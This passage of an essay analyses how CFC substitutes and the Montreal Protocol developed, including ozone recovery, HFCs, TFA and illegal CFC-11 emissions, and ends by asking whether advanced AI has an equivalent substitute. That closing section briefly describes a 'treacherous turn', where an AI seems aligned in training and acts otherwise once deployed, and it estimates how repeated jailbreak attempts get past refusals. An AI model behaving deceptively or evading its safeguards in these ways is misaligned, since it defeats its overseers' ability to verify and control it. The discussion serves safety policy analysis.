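Dugoua acknowledges part of this. Her estimate covers the signing, the ratifications, the tighter limits agreed in London and Copenhagen, and the national laws that implemented them, including the American Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. All the high-income countries ratified between April and December 1988, so she could not separate the effect of ratifying by comparing early countries with late ones. She assumes that without a treaty, governments would have done little on their own. That is reasonable for most countries,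 but Sunstein would dispute it for the United States. If Congress would have restricted CFCs anyway, some of the patents resulted from American law rather than the treaty.

The timing of the patents doesn't settle whether the substitutes or the treaty came first. Patents rose clearly from 1989, two years after the signing. In the energy study, patents followed a price change by an average of 3.7 years. With that lag, the research behind the 1989 patents would have begun in 1985, the year the ozone hole was reported. But some patents come quickly, so the research could plausibly have begun in 1987. The flat patent count up to that year suggests that neither the hole nor the American threats had prompted much invention by then.

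Companies' recollections point to an earlier start. The refrigerant makers and equipment manufacturers interviewed by Shedlick and colleagues said they had anticipated the treaty, whereas Dugoua suggests that the flat trend may mean few did. The interviews took place about a decade later, and companies tend to remember having seen changes coming. A company could also expect a treaty but wait until it was signed before spending money, roughly as DuPont did.

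Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the treaty to a mixture of DuPont's interests, the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of American rules. The same mixture probably explains the patents. New evidence about ozone mattered to chemical companies largely because it made stricter limits more likely. DuPont had known the theory for years when it stopped its research, and it started spending heavily once it expected governments to act. The patent study is therefore strong evidence that companies developed the new chemicals because they expected limits, but much weaker evidence about how many they would have developed if the United States had acted alone.

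### How a modest cut can lead to a ban

Governments agreed in 1990 to end CFC consumption, having refused to do so in 1987. This is puzzling if, as Barrett's model holds, governments only sign treaties that cost them little. Dugoua's explanation is that the first treaty lowered the expected cost of the next cut. It required about as much as industry thought feasible, but it was binding, so companies had to work on substitutes. Governments could then agree to more.

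In a 2021 version of the study, Dugoua puts this into an equation:

cₜ = cₜ₋₁ × (1 − r)^qₜ₋₁

Here c is the cost of cutting in a given period, q is the size of the cut, and r is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each unit that countries cut in one period lowers the cost in the next by the fraction r.

Suppose that each further percentage point cut from CFC use costs more than the last. In the first period, the cost rises by $2 million per point, so the 50th point costs $100 million and the 100th costs $200 million. If governments will pay at most $100 million for a point, they agree to cut 50%.

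With a learning rate of 1%, that cut multiplies the cost by 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6. The 2 becomes 1.21, and governments can now cut as much as 100 ÷ 1.21, or 83%. The third agreement starts from a cost of about 0.53, so the last percentage point costs only $53 million and governments agree to a complete ban.

| Learning rate | First agreement | Second agreement | Third agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
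| 0 | 50% cut | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 83% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Governments in this example agree to more only because the price falls, not because they become more generous or more worried. With no learning, they stay at 50%, so the argument depends on r, which Dugoua assumes rather than estimates from the history of CFCs. Her patent counts show that companies did more research, but the model holds only if that research made the cuts cheaper. For refrigerants it did, since HFC-134a ended up much less expensive than forecast.

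The equation also gets the order of events slightly wrong, because it makes learning depend on cuts that countries have already made. When governments agreed in June 1990 to end CFC consumption, the treaty had only frozen it at the 1986 level, and the first required reduction was three years away. DuPont and ICI were already opening plants for HFC-134a because they expected cuts. Dugoua argues that the signing itself changed companies' expectations, but the equation leaves this out. If expectations prompted most of the research, a modest limit will prompt much less when companies believe it will stay modest. The Montreal Protocol required governments to review the limits in 1990, which gave companies good reason to expect stricter ones.

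The model works only if governments are willing to take a first step, and Sunstein's argument helps explain when they are. He compares Montreal with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which the United States refused to ratify because officials of both parties thought its costs would far exceed its benefits. He deliberately sets aside the possibility that Kyoto might have started a series of broader agreements, and Dugoua's whole case rests on that possibility. Yet a series cannot begin if the most important country rejects the first agreement. American self-interest explains why governments could agree on the 1987 cut, while induced innovation does more to explain the later phase-out.

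### Which uses had a substitute in 1987

The availability of a substitute still has to be judged separately for each use of CFCs. A substitute could be identified (known on paper or in the laboratory), developed (proven at scale) or competitive (bought even without regulation).

| Use | Share of CFC sales, 1986 | Leading substitute | Stage in September 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | 25% | Hydrocarbons, pumps, roll-ons | Competitive |
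| Foam packaging | Part of 26% for all foam | HCFC-22 | Nearly developed, awaiting US approval for food packaging |
| Insulating foam | Part of 26% for all foam | HCFC-141b | Identified |
| Refrigerators, car air conditioners | Most of 25% for all cooling | HFC-134a | Identified |
| Electronics solvents | Most of 20% for all solvents | Water-based cleaning, no-clean soldering | Between identified and developed |
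| Asthma inhalers | Small part of aerosols | HFC-134a, dry powders | Identified |

For spray cans, the substitute came more than a decade before the treaty. A limit on CFCs was enough to get the remaining manufacturers to switch, and little new research was necessary.

Solvents are the least clear case. AT&T announced its water-based process four months after the signing, so its engineers must have begun work on it before the treaty existed. Other electronics companies still had to show that such methods worked on their own products, and most did so under the treaty's deadlines.

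In refrigeration and insulating foam, limits or the threat of them came before manufacturers could buy substitutes. Chemists already knew the formulas, and few governments would have accepted limits on refrigerants if chemists had been unable to name a candidate. DuPont's 1986 forecast of success in five years rested on that knowledge, but the transition was not yet under way.

Reducing CFC use in spray cans could alone have achieved about half of a 50% cut in world consumption. Andersen and colleagues report that an international team of experts, assembled by the EPA in 1987, thought capturing and recycling refrigerants and solvents would cost less than the new chemicals and could begin sooner. With recycling and reductions in some foam packaging, companies could probably have met the original target using methods they already had or could soon adopt, but those methods were not enough for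 a complete phase-out.

The United States was in a harder position than these world figures suggest. Its companies had nearly all given up CFC sprays by 1978, and the treaty measured cuts from 1986, so they had already made their easiest reductions. European countries could still make much of their cut in aerosols. Sunstein's claim that American manufacturers had already begun a transition fits them rather badly, because they had finished the easy part and stopped work on the rest.

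Whether the substitutes came first also depends on which agreement one means. Falkner argues that technological innovation drove the revisions of the treaty, and the dates support him. When governments met in Copenhagen in 1992 to bring the end of CFC consumption forward to 1996, DuPont and ICI had been commercially producing HFC-134a, a substitute for the refrigerant in household refrigerators, for two years. Negotiators had no such substitute when the treaty was signed in 1987.

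## What the phase-out achieved and what hazards remained

Industrial countries had stopped making CFCs for almost every use by 1996, and developing countries had done so by 2010. The CFCs already in the air will take many more decades to disappear. If a gas has an average lifetime of τ years, the share of a release still in the air after t years is roughly e^(−t/τ). The table applies this formula to a tonne of each gas released in 1990.

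| Gas | Lifetime | Still in the air in 2026 | Still in the air in 2066 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 52 years | 50% | 23% |
| CFC-12 | 100 years | 70% | 47% |
| HCFC-22 | 12 years | 5% | 0.2% |
| HFC-134a | 14 years | 8% | 0.4% |

The substitutes clear from the air much faster than CFCs such as CFC-12. If HFC-134a turned out to be a mistake, nearly all of it would be gone within two or three decades of the last leak.

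### The ozone layer in 2025 and 2026

Satellite and ground measurements show that ozone thinned from the 1970s to the mid-1990s and has recovered slowly since about 2000 (Steinbrecht, Weber and colleagues, *Stratospheric Ozone*, 2026). If governments keep their current policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the assessment that scientists prepared for the treaty's members in 2022. The next assessment's core report, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026 and may revise those dates. Some news reports already give the 2070s for the Antarctic, including The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), which gives no source for the date.

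By convention, ozone recovery is measured against 1980 levels. The air in 1980 already held chlorine from half a century of CFC use, so ozone can return to its 1980 level while nearly half of the CFC-12 released in 1990 is still in the atmosphere.

The last two Antarctic ozone holes seem inconsistent with each other. Scientists define the hole as the area where the ozone overhead is below 220 Dobson units, meaning it would form a layer less than 2.2 mm thick at ground-level pressure.

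| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average area, 7 September to 13 October | 18.7 million km² | 25 million km² |
| Rank by area | Fifth smallest since 1992 | Seventh largest since 1979 |
| Polar vortex | Weak, broke up early | Strong and persistent |

The 2025 figures are from WMO, and the 2026 figures are from Rediff's *Ozone Layer Healing* (2026), which reports NASA's data. The two rankings start in different years, and the longer one includes the small holes of the early 1980s, when ozone loss was only beginning.

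The difference between the two years came mostly from the weather. Large-scale waves rise from the lower atmosphere and break in the stratosphere, where they slow the ring of winds around the pole, called the polar vortex, and warm the air inside it. Fewer of the clouds that turn chlorine into its reactive form develop in warmer air. In 2025 the vortex was already weaker than normal in August, according to Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), and a warming in September led it to break up early. WMO (2026) reports a maximum ozone shortfall of 36.7 million tons that year, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010.

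In August and September 2026 the waves were unusually weak. Amy Butler of NOAA, quoted in TRT Haber's *Dünya'nın ozon tabakasındaki delik 2026'da ABD'nin iki katından fazla büyüdü* (2026), said this kept the strongest winds a few degrees of latitude further from the pole, which enlarged the area where ozone could disappear. The hole was wide but fairly shallow. Ozone inside it stayed higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat.

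Chlorine can't explain why the hole's average area grew by a third in one year. The amount of chlorine in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared, which is little more than 1% a year. The NASA scientist Paul Newman estimates that with chlorine at its level of 25 years earlier, the 2025 hole would have been more than 1 million square miles (2.6 million km²) larger, and the 2026 hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger. So the treaty made both holes smaller, and the ranking of either one is weak evidence about recovery. Newman also cites holes that form later in the season as a sign of healing. That may be true over the long run, but WMO reported that depletion began relatively early in 2025.

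Ozone is recovering, though perhaps slightly behind schedule. The recovery is easier to see about 42 km up, where chlorine and temperature affect ozone more than winds do. Ozone there in 2025 matched or exceeded its level in the previous few years. But Steinbrecht and colleagues note that recent values are at the low end of what climate models simulate, perhaps because the models contain too little chlorine. Lower down, smoke from the 2020 Australian fires and the 2022 Hunga Tonga eruption kept southern ozone below the simulations until 2023.

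Ultraviolet light at the ground can increase even as the ozone layer recovers. Annual doses in parts of Europe have risen by as much as 20% since 1995, and thinner cloud cover accounts for about 80% of the increase, according to *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando* (2026).

### The world without the treaty

Scientists estimate what the phase-out achieved by modeling an atmosphere in which it never happened. In the best-known version, published in 2009, Newman and colleagues assumed that production of ozone-depleting substances grew by 3% a year and ran a model that links chemistry, sunlight and winds. The simulated world lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The Antarctic hole lasted all year. In the 2050s, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere collapsed almost to zero because the air there had cooled enough for the cloud chemistry that causes the polar hole to begin. Skin-burning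 ultraviolet light more than doubled in northern summers.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 3% annual growth, which triples production in 37 years and brings it to ten times its 1986 level by 2065. CFC use outside aerosols had grown by roughly 5% a year between 1976 and 1986, so 3% was reasonable for the first few decades. But falling aerosol sales had cancelled out that growth, and a world without the Montreal Protocol would probably have had more national bans as the damage became visible. The 2065 figure therefore best describes a world that did nothing at all. A world with some national laws but no treaty would fall somewhere between that and the real one.

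A 2015 study by Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues combined the actual weather up to 2013 with the chlorine that the treaty had kept out of the air. They found that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been 40% larger by 2013, and the unusually cold winter of 2011 would have produced a deep hole over the Arctic. These effects are smaller than a 67% loss, but the estimate is much safer because it depends less on distant projections.

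CFCs also warm the planet, so the treaty slowed climate change before any government set out to use it for that. IISD reports an estimate that the original measures avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050. Ozone is a greenhouse gas too, so destroying it has a cooling effect that cancels part of the warming from CFCs. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) also accounted for strong ultraviolet light stunting plants, which then store less carbon. In their model, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century without the treaty, enough to add another 0.5 to 1.0°C of warming. The range is wide because experiments disagree about how badly ultraviolet light harms plant growth, and few have tested doses close to those in the simulation.

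### From CFCs to HFCs

Each generation of CFC substitutes removed the worst hazard of the chemicals it replaced, but either left a smaller hazard or revealed one that nobody had been regulating.

| Gas | Treaty ODP | Warming over 100 years (CO₂ = 1) | What remained or appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 10,900 | |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 | Some ozone loss, and a potent by-product, HFC-23 |
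| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 | Warming |
| R-410A | 0 | 2,088 | Warming, above that of HCFC-22 |
| HFO-1234yf | 0 | Below 5 | Mild flammability, trifluoroacetic acid |

The warming figures for the CFC, the HCFC and the HFC come from the treaty, and the figure for R-410A is the average of the figures for its two ingredients, HFC-32 (675) and HFC-125 (3,500).

Replacing CFCs with HCFCs removed most of the harm to ozone. But a factory making HCFC-22 also makes some HFC-23, usually around 3% by weight, and a kilogram of HFC-23 warms as much as 14,800 kg of carbon dioxide. Venting the by-product from a tonne of HCFC-22 therefore causes as much warming as about 440 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a quarter of what the HCFC-22 itself would cause if it all leaked. Burning the HFC-23 prevents this, and the treaty now requires producers to destroy it as far as practicable. Air measurements still show more HFC-23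 than countries' reports account for. In Kigali in November 2026, governments responded by encouraging countries to share emissions data voluntarily and asking for more scientific analysis, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they still warm the climate. How much less HFC-134a warms it than CFC-12 depends on the period counted. Over a century, a kilogram of CFC-12 causes about 7.6 times as much warming as a kilogram of HFC-134a, based on the treaty's 100-year global warming potentials (10,900 ÷ 1,430). This is because CFC-12 traps about 1.7 times as much heat per kilogram while it is in the air, and it stays there longer. Over the first century, a kilogram of CFC-12 spends the equivalent of 63 full years in the air, compared with 14 for HFC-134a. That is 4.5 times as long, and 1.7 × 4.5 is about 7.6.

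Over 20 years the gap is much narrower, because most of the HFC-134a remains in the atmosphere for much of that time. In 2007 the UN's climate panel put the 20-year global warming potential of CFC-12 at 11,000 and that of HFC-134a at 3,830, a ratio of 2.9. For warming in the next two decades, HFC-134a is therefore a smaller improvement on CFC-12 than the usual comparison suggests.

R-410A replaced HCFC-22 in home air conditioners. It does not deplete ozone, but it warms the climate about 15% more per kilogram. Regulators had required the replacement to be safe for ozone and for people, and R-410A met both requirements.

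The industry's own review reported in 1989 that HFCs warm the climate, but this mattered little while the quantities were small. By 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year, mainly because HFCs were replacing the CFCs and HCFCs that the treaty was phasing out, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The treaty then had to reduce the use of HFCs, which it had helped to increase.

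### The Kigali Amendment

In October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs, the first substances in the treaty that don't deplete ozone. The legal basis was the 1985 Vienna Convention, under which governments had negotiated the Montreal Protocol and which also covers harmful changes in climate that affect the ozone layer. Members used the Protocol because substitutes already existed for many uses of HFCs, so limits on production and consumption suited these chemicals better than the emissions targets of the climate treaties.

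| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 2019 | 85% | 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% | 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85% | 2047 |

The percentages are cuts from each group's baseline. The amendment leaves 15 to 20% of that baseline in place indefinitely, whereas the 1992 schedule for CFCs went to zero. One reason is asthma inhalers, which switched from CFCs to HFCs and now need a second replacement propellant that meets the same demand for medical evidence. Some fire-suppression systems, such as those on aircraft, also have no fully workable alternative.

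World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment. The Secretariat expects it to prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon-dioxide-equivalent emissions by 2050, which would avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. These estimates are based on HFC emissions nearly tripling between 2020 and 2050 without the amendment. Some of that growth would probably not have happened anyway, since the European Union, for example, had begun restricting HFCs in car air conditioners ten years before the amendment.

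### HFOs and trifluoroacetic acid

Hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs) are HFCs with a double bond between two carbon atoms, which reacts readily with hydroxyl radicals in the air. As a result, HFO-1234yf, which has replaced HFC-134a in most new cars in Europe and North America, lasts less than two weeks in the atmosphere and causes very little warming. The double bond's reactivity also makes it mildly flammable.

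Almost every molecule of HFO-1234yf becomes trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which lasts much longer than the refrigerant and falls to the ground in rain. The two molecules have the same weight, so a kilogram of HFO-1234yf yields about a kilogram of TFA. Only 7 to 20% of HFC-134a molecules form TFA, so a kilogram yields between 0.08 and 0.22 kg. Replacing a tonne of leaked HFC-134a with a tonne of leaked HFO-1234yf therefore avoids about 1,430 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and adds at least 780 kg of TFA.

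No known natural process breaks TFA down at a significant rate. It dissolves in water, ordinary treatment plants don't remove it, and it builds up in groundwater and in lakes without an outlet. Scientists who advise the treaty's members concluded in 2022 that the amounts expected from refrigerants this century would stay far below those that harm people or wildlife. Hans Peter Arp and colleagues argued in 2024 against relying on such comparisons, because concentrations are rising irreversibly and TFA also comes from pesticides and other chemicals. Germany has since proposed that the EU classify TFA as toxic to reproduction, based on animal studies that used doses much higher than people now receive.

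The two sides mostly accept the same measurements but disagree about how much TFA's permanence matters when there is no evidence of harm at current levels. The history of CFCs weakens the case for being relaxed, since they too were persistent and seemed harmless. It weakens that case less than it might appear to, because by 1974 chemists had identified a specific mechanism by which CFCs would do worldwide damage. Nobody has proposed a comparable mechanism for TFA, so the case for caution rests only on irreversibility.

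Campaigners have taken the issue to the treaty's meetings. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* reports that in November 2026 a group of organisations from seven countries named pollution from fluorinated refrigerants as an emerging threat. They meant PFAS, a large family of persistent fluorinated compounds that includes TFA under the broadest definitions. Hydrocarbons, which German refrigerators have used since the 1990s, avoid both problems but bring back the fire risk that CFCs were adopted to avoid.

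### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

By 2010, reported production of CFC-11 for foam and refrigeration was at or near zero. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that unreported production was probably taking place.

Scientists estimated CFC-11 emissions from the rate at which the gas was disappearing from the air. Suppose the air holds 230 parts per trillion of CFC-11. With a lifetime of 52 years, it should lose 230 ÷ 52, or about 4.4 parts, in a year if nobody releases any more. If the measured drop is only 2.0 parts, new emissions must have supplied the other 2.4. One part per trillion in the atmosphere weighs about 23,000 tonnes, so emissions were about 55,000 tonnes. If the drop then shrinks to 1.4 parts, emissions must have risen to 69,000 tonnes. These are round numbers, but the real estimate was similar, with annual emissions about 13,000 tonnes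 higher after 2012. Old foam could account for much of the total, but it leaks gradually, and there was no reason for the leaks to speed up in 2012.

The gap between CFC-11 concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which placed the source in the north, and other gases that arrived in Hawaii with the CFC-11 pointed to eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the emissions using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

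Foam makers used CFC-11 because it was cheap and made good insulation, while HCFC-141b, the legal substitute for blowing foam, had become scarcer and more expensive as its own limits took effect. In the terms used earlier, HCFC-141b was a developed substitute but had never become a competitive one, so the ban on CFC-11 worked only where someone enforced it.

China inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, and emissions from eastern China returned to their pre-2013 level. Two further *Nature* papers in 2021 confirmed the decline. The episode delayed the ozone layer's recovery by no more than a small amount, largely because scientists published the evidence within a few years and the Chinese government acted on it.

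Unlocated emissions and gaps in monitoring should temper the success. Eastern China accounted for only 40 to 60% of the global rise, or somewhat more, and scientists never located the rest. They could detect eastern China's emissions because two stations happened to be in the right place, but large parts of the world have no such station. In November 2026 the treaty's members discussed building more, particularly in the global South, but failed to agree on how host countries would run them.

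### Banks and feedstocks

Most of the 52,000 tonnes of CFC-11 emitted in 2019 came from banks, the CFCs held in old foam, refrigerators and other equipment. These emissions don't violate the treaty, which limits production and consumption and leaves emissions from existing equipment to national governments. Megan Lickley and colleagues (2020) estimated that the remaining CFC banks, if nobody captures them, could delay the recovery of Antarctic ozone by about six years and warm the climate as much as 9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide would.

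CFCs are easier to recover from some banks than others. A technician can pump the refrigerant out of an air conditioner in minutes. Foam is the largest remaining bank of CFC-11 and the most expensive to collect, because it sits in small amounts inside walls and roofs, and demolition crews would have to separate it from rubble before anyone could burn the gas it holds.

CFC substitutes have also accumulated in equipment. Equipment in Vietnam held about 49,000 tonnes of HCFCs and HFCs in 2024, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026), and releasing it all would be equivalent to emitting 85 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The treaty's Multilateral Fund is now funding 127 developing countries to inventory such stocks and plan how to collect and destroy them.

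Feedstocks, by contrast, involve new production. Chemical companies still make large quantities of controlled substances as raw material. Negotiators exempted this use from the treaty on the assumption that factories would emit only 0.5% of what they produce. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate the rate at about 3.6%, from measurements of about 50 gases taken between 1978 and 2023.

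Feedstock production has also been rising, although the negotiators expected it to fall. Some of the growth comes from making the substitutes. Carbon tetrachloride, which depletes ozone and was once the raw material for CFC-11 and CFC-12, is now a raw material for HFO-1234yf. Reimann and colleagues calculate that if factories keep losing 3.6% of their feedstock, the ozone layer over the middle latitudes will recover about 7 years later than it otherwise would, with a range of 6 to 11 years. This projection depends on industry's demand for feedstock through 2100, which is hard to predict. The leak rate is more certain, and better seals and capture equipment could lower it without a new substitute.

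Governments have debated the problem, but in November 2025 they postponed a decision on feedstocks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The Secretariat's figure that the treaty has phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances excludes feedstocks.

The treaty also doesn't control nitrous oxide, which comes largely from fertilised soil and destroys ozone through a cycle like chlorine's. In July 2026 Lesotho proposed asking the expert panels for more information about the gas, then withdrew the proposal at once. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin records a heated debate anyway, in which some delegates argued that nitrous oxide lies outside the protocol's scope. Farmers can waste less fertiliser, but they have no substitute comparable to HFC-134a, because no known product can replace fertiliser without releasing some nitrous oxide.

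## What a substitute for advanced AI would have to do

A substitute replaces a particular product and removes a particular harm. CFC-12 was a gas that kept food cold but depleted the ozone layer. With advanced AI, both the product and the harm are harder to define.

Agentic AI is the product that causes the most concern. It pursues goals by taking actions over many steps, rather than only answering questions. To fix a bug in a program, for example, it might read the code, make a plan, edit files, run tests, and start again if they fail.

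A substitute would have to avoid the serious damage that capable AI systems could cause through loss of control or misuse. In a loss of control, a system pursues something its developers never intended, and people cannot stop or correct it in time. In misuse, the system works as designed, but someone directs it to do harm, such as attacking a power grid. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adds systemic harms, such as mass unemployment, that can occur even if every system behaves well. A substitute that did the same work would displace the same workers, so it would not prevent that unemployment.

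Loss of control is a failure of alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend.

### Four tests from the refrigerator

HFC-134a succeeded as a substitute for CFC-12 because it met four conditions:

- It did the same job. Once manufacturers had redesigned their machines around it, a refrigerator kept food as cold as before.
- It lacked the harmful property, chlorine.
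- Scientists could check this before anyone sold it. The formula shows that there is no chlorine, and laboratory measurements show how fast the gas breaks down in air. Nobody had to release it into the stratosphere to find out. Reviewers reported on its effects in 1989, a year before the first commercial plants opened.
- Users could bear the cost. At the 2015 price of $7 a kilogram, the 0.2 kg in a typical refrigerator cost $1.40. Legal Planet's *Climate Change Ozone Depletion and the New York Times* (2019) argues that ending ozone-depleting chemicals was such a good bargain, largely because substitutes were available or likely, that rich countries could afford to pay poorer ones to take part.

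HFC-134a qualifies as a substitute only because the harm in question is ozone loss. It is also a strong greenhouse gas, and *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) describes the switch as swapping an acute crisis for a contribution to a chronic one. Whether an AI system qualifies as a substitute would likewise depend on the harm, since a system could reduce the risk of loss of control without reducing the risk of misuse.

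### Separating the function from the harm

According to the main argument that AI has no comparable substitute, chemists could keep the cooling CFCs provided and remove the harm because cooling does not depend on chlorine reaching the stratosphere. Buyers of agentic AI, by contrast, pay for its ability to plan and act, and that same ability makes it dangerous. A replacement without the danger would therefore be worth little to them.

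The claim about cooling is true, but it makes the chemists' task sound too easy. A CFC refrigerant cools inside a sealed pipe and harms ozone only after it leaks, years later and many kilometres up. Chemists could do without chlorine, but they still needed a stable gas, and a gas that lasts for years in a compressor may also last long enough to reach the stratosphere. HFC-134a avoided this problem because hydroxyl radicals break it down in the open air but are absent from a sealed compressor. Chemists could separate function from harm because conditions where the gas was useful differed from conditions where it did damage.

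The claim that buyers pay for planning and acting holds for agents but not for all AI. A program that translates letters or predicts the shapes of proteins can be valuable without taking any action. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose giving one international facility a monopoly on advanced AI while leaving others free to develop narrow systems, which are built for particular tasks. As with CFCs, whether a substitute would work depends on the use, and how much advanced AI narrow systems could replace depends on their design.

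The claim that useful abilities are also dangerous has better support. Grey and Segerie point out that a system that writes better code might also write code to copy itself, and that one that understands people's preferences might learn to manipulate them. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, a talk based on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says that more powerful AI is directly correlated with more dangerous AI. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, goes further and classes some abilities as hazards in themselves. Chin's example is a model's biological knowledge, which could help medical researchers or someone making a weapon.

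A correlation between power and danger leaves room for exceptions, and the overlap differs from one skill to another. An agent that handles refunds doesn't need to know virology, so a developer could leave that knowledge out without removing anything the buyer wanted. But an agent that looks for security holes takes much the same steps whether it works for the network's owner or for an intruder. The difference is who is asking and who owns the network, and a system often cannot verify either. Skills like this have no equivalent of the hydroxyl radicals that break down most of a substitute refrigerant before it reaches the ozone layer.

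### The reply that the harm lies in the goals

One can reply that ability does no damage by itself, so the dangerous ingredient must be unreliable goals. The counterpart of HFC-134a would then be an aligned system with the same abilities. Hausenloy and colleagues offer a kind of existence proof, noting that humans have human-level intelligence and no single human has brought about human extinction.

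The reply works well against loss of control, which by definition involves a system pursuing something its developers did not intend. It gives less reason to think that anyone could build a safe system and recognise it. People work at human speed and cannot be copied, so the example of humans is weak evidence about faster systems that run in many copies. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that their safer designs could not compete with today's opaque systems given more computing power. They call the loss a "safety tax", and they admitted in 2023 that substantial evidence for such designs was lacking. If the loss were large enough, the replacement would no longer do the same job at a bearable cost.

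Checking a system before sale is the harder problem. A chemist can tell from the formula CF₂Cl₂ that the molecule contains chlorine, but no one can read an AI model's goals from the billions of numbers set by training. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an opinion article on the OECD's AI policy site, says that developers probably cannot prove that many current language models will stay within set limits. One reason is that nobody can trace why a model produces a particular output. The other is that these models learn by imitating people, who often do unsafe things, so a full analysis would probably find violations.

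Developers can still test behaviour, and Chin notes that the leading companies' safety frameworks generally include tests for certain dangerous abilities. Developers learn more from these tests about what a system can do than about what it would do. Grey and Segerie describe the possibility of a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems aligned during training but shows other priorities once it is in use and capable enough to act on them. Refrigerants don't present this problem, because HFC-134a reacts with hydroxyl radicals in the same way whether or not it is being tested.

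The article on the OECD site argues that regulators should demand proof of safety. Nuclear operators must show that the probability of failure is extremely low before they start a reactor, even if nobody yet knows how to build one that meets this standard. A similar rule for AI would require developers to prove their systems safe before selling them, although it might keep every system off the market for a long time.

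### Misuse would remain

Alignment alone does not stop misuse. Some people want to use AI for harm, and a system that faithfully carried out its user's wishes would help them. CFC substitutes did not have this problem, because nobody bought a refrigerator in order to destroy ozone, and HFC-134a could not be used to destroy it anyway.

Defenders of the reply can point out that alignment covers the intentions of developers as well as users. A system could follow the developer's rules when the two conflict and refuse to help with a weapon. But the refusal would have to hold against people looking for a way round it, who use "jailbreaks", prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. Take a system that refuses 99.99% of harmful requests, and a person who tries 10,000 different wordings. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

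1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

Real attackers learn from their failures, so they would probably do better than this. A defect rate of one in 10,000 would be excellent for most products, but here it protects against careless users and hardly at all against determined ones, unless the developer also notices the attempts and cuts them off.

A system perfectly aligned with its developer also does not protect against misuse by that developer, and Grey and Segerie list companies and states among those who might misuse AI.

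Hausenloy and colleagues accept that even a safely designed system could be dangerous in the wrong hands. They propose keeping it in a guarded facility, on computers cut off from the internet, with close checks on staff. These measures are like capturing refrigerant so that it doesn't leak, and they would be needed on top of any substitute. They also limit who can use the system, so it would not replace advanced AI for most buyers.

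An aligned system could therefore be a real substitute where the risk is loss of control, if someone could verify that it was aligned. It would be at best a partial substitute where the risk is misuse.

### The missing unit of measure

Governments could set a limit on CFCs because they could measure the harm in ODP-tonnes, the weight of each substance multiplied by its ozone depletion potential (ODP). A substance's ODP did not depend on who used it, so "50% of the 1986 level" had an exact meaning. Measuring in ODP-tonnes also favored substitutes in proportion to how much ozone they spared.

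AI has no agreed unit like this. The usual stand-in is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has practical advantages, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and Scher estimates that roughly three factories make the main component of nearly all of them. Baxter, in *The Architecture of the Threshold*, calls compute today's equivalent of measured CFC production. That comparison is fair, but CFC production was only half of the calculation, and AI has no equivalent of the other half, the ODP.

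A tonne of CFC-12 destroys about as much ozone now as it did in 1986, but the danger from a given amount of compute can change. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations for training runs outside the facility they propose. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects AI to keep improving under such a cap, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same compute. If better methods halved the operations needed for a given ability every year (a rate chosen only for illustration), a run at the ceiling after three years would match one that had needed 8 × 10²⁴ operations at the start. To hold ability steady, governments would have to lower the ceiling to 1.25 × 10²³. Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering it over time, but regulators would have to know how fast methods were improving.

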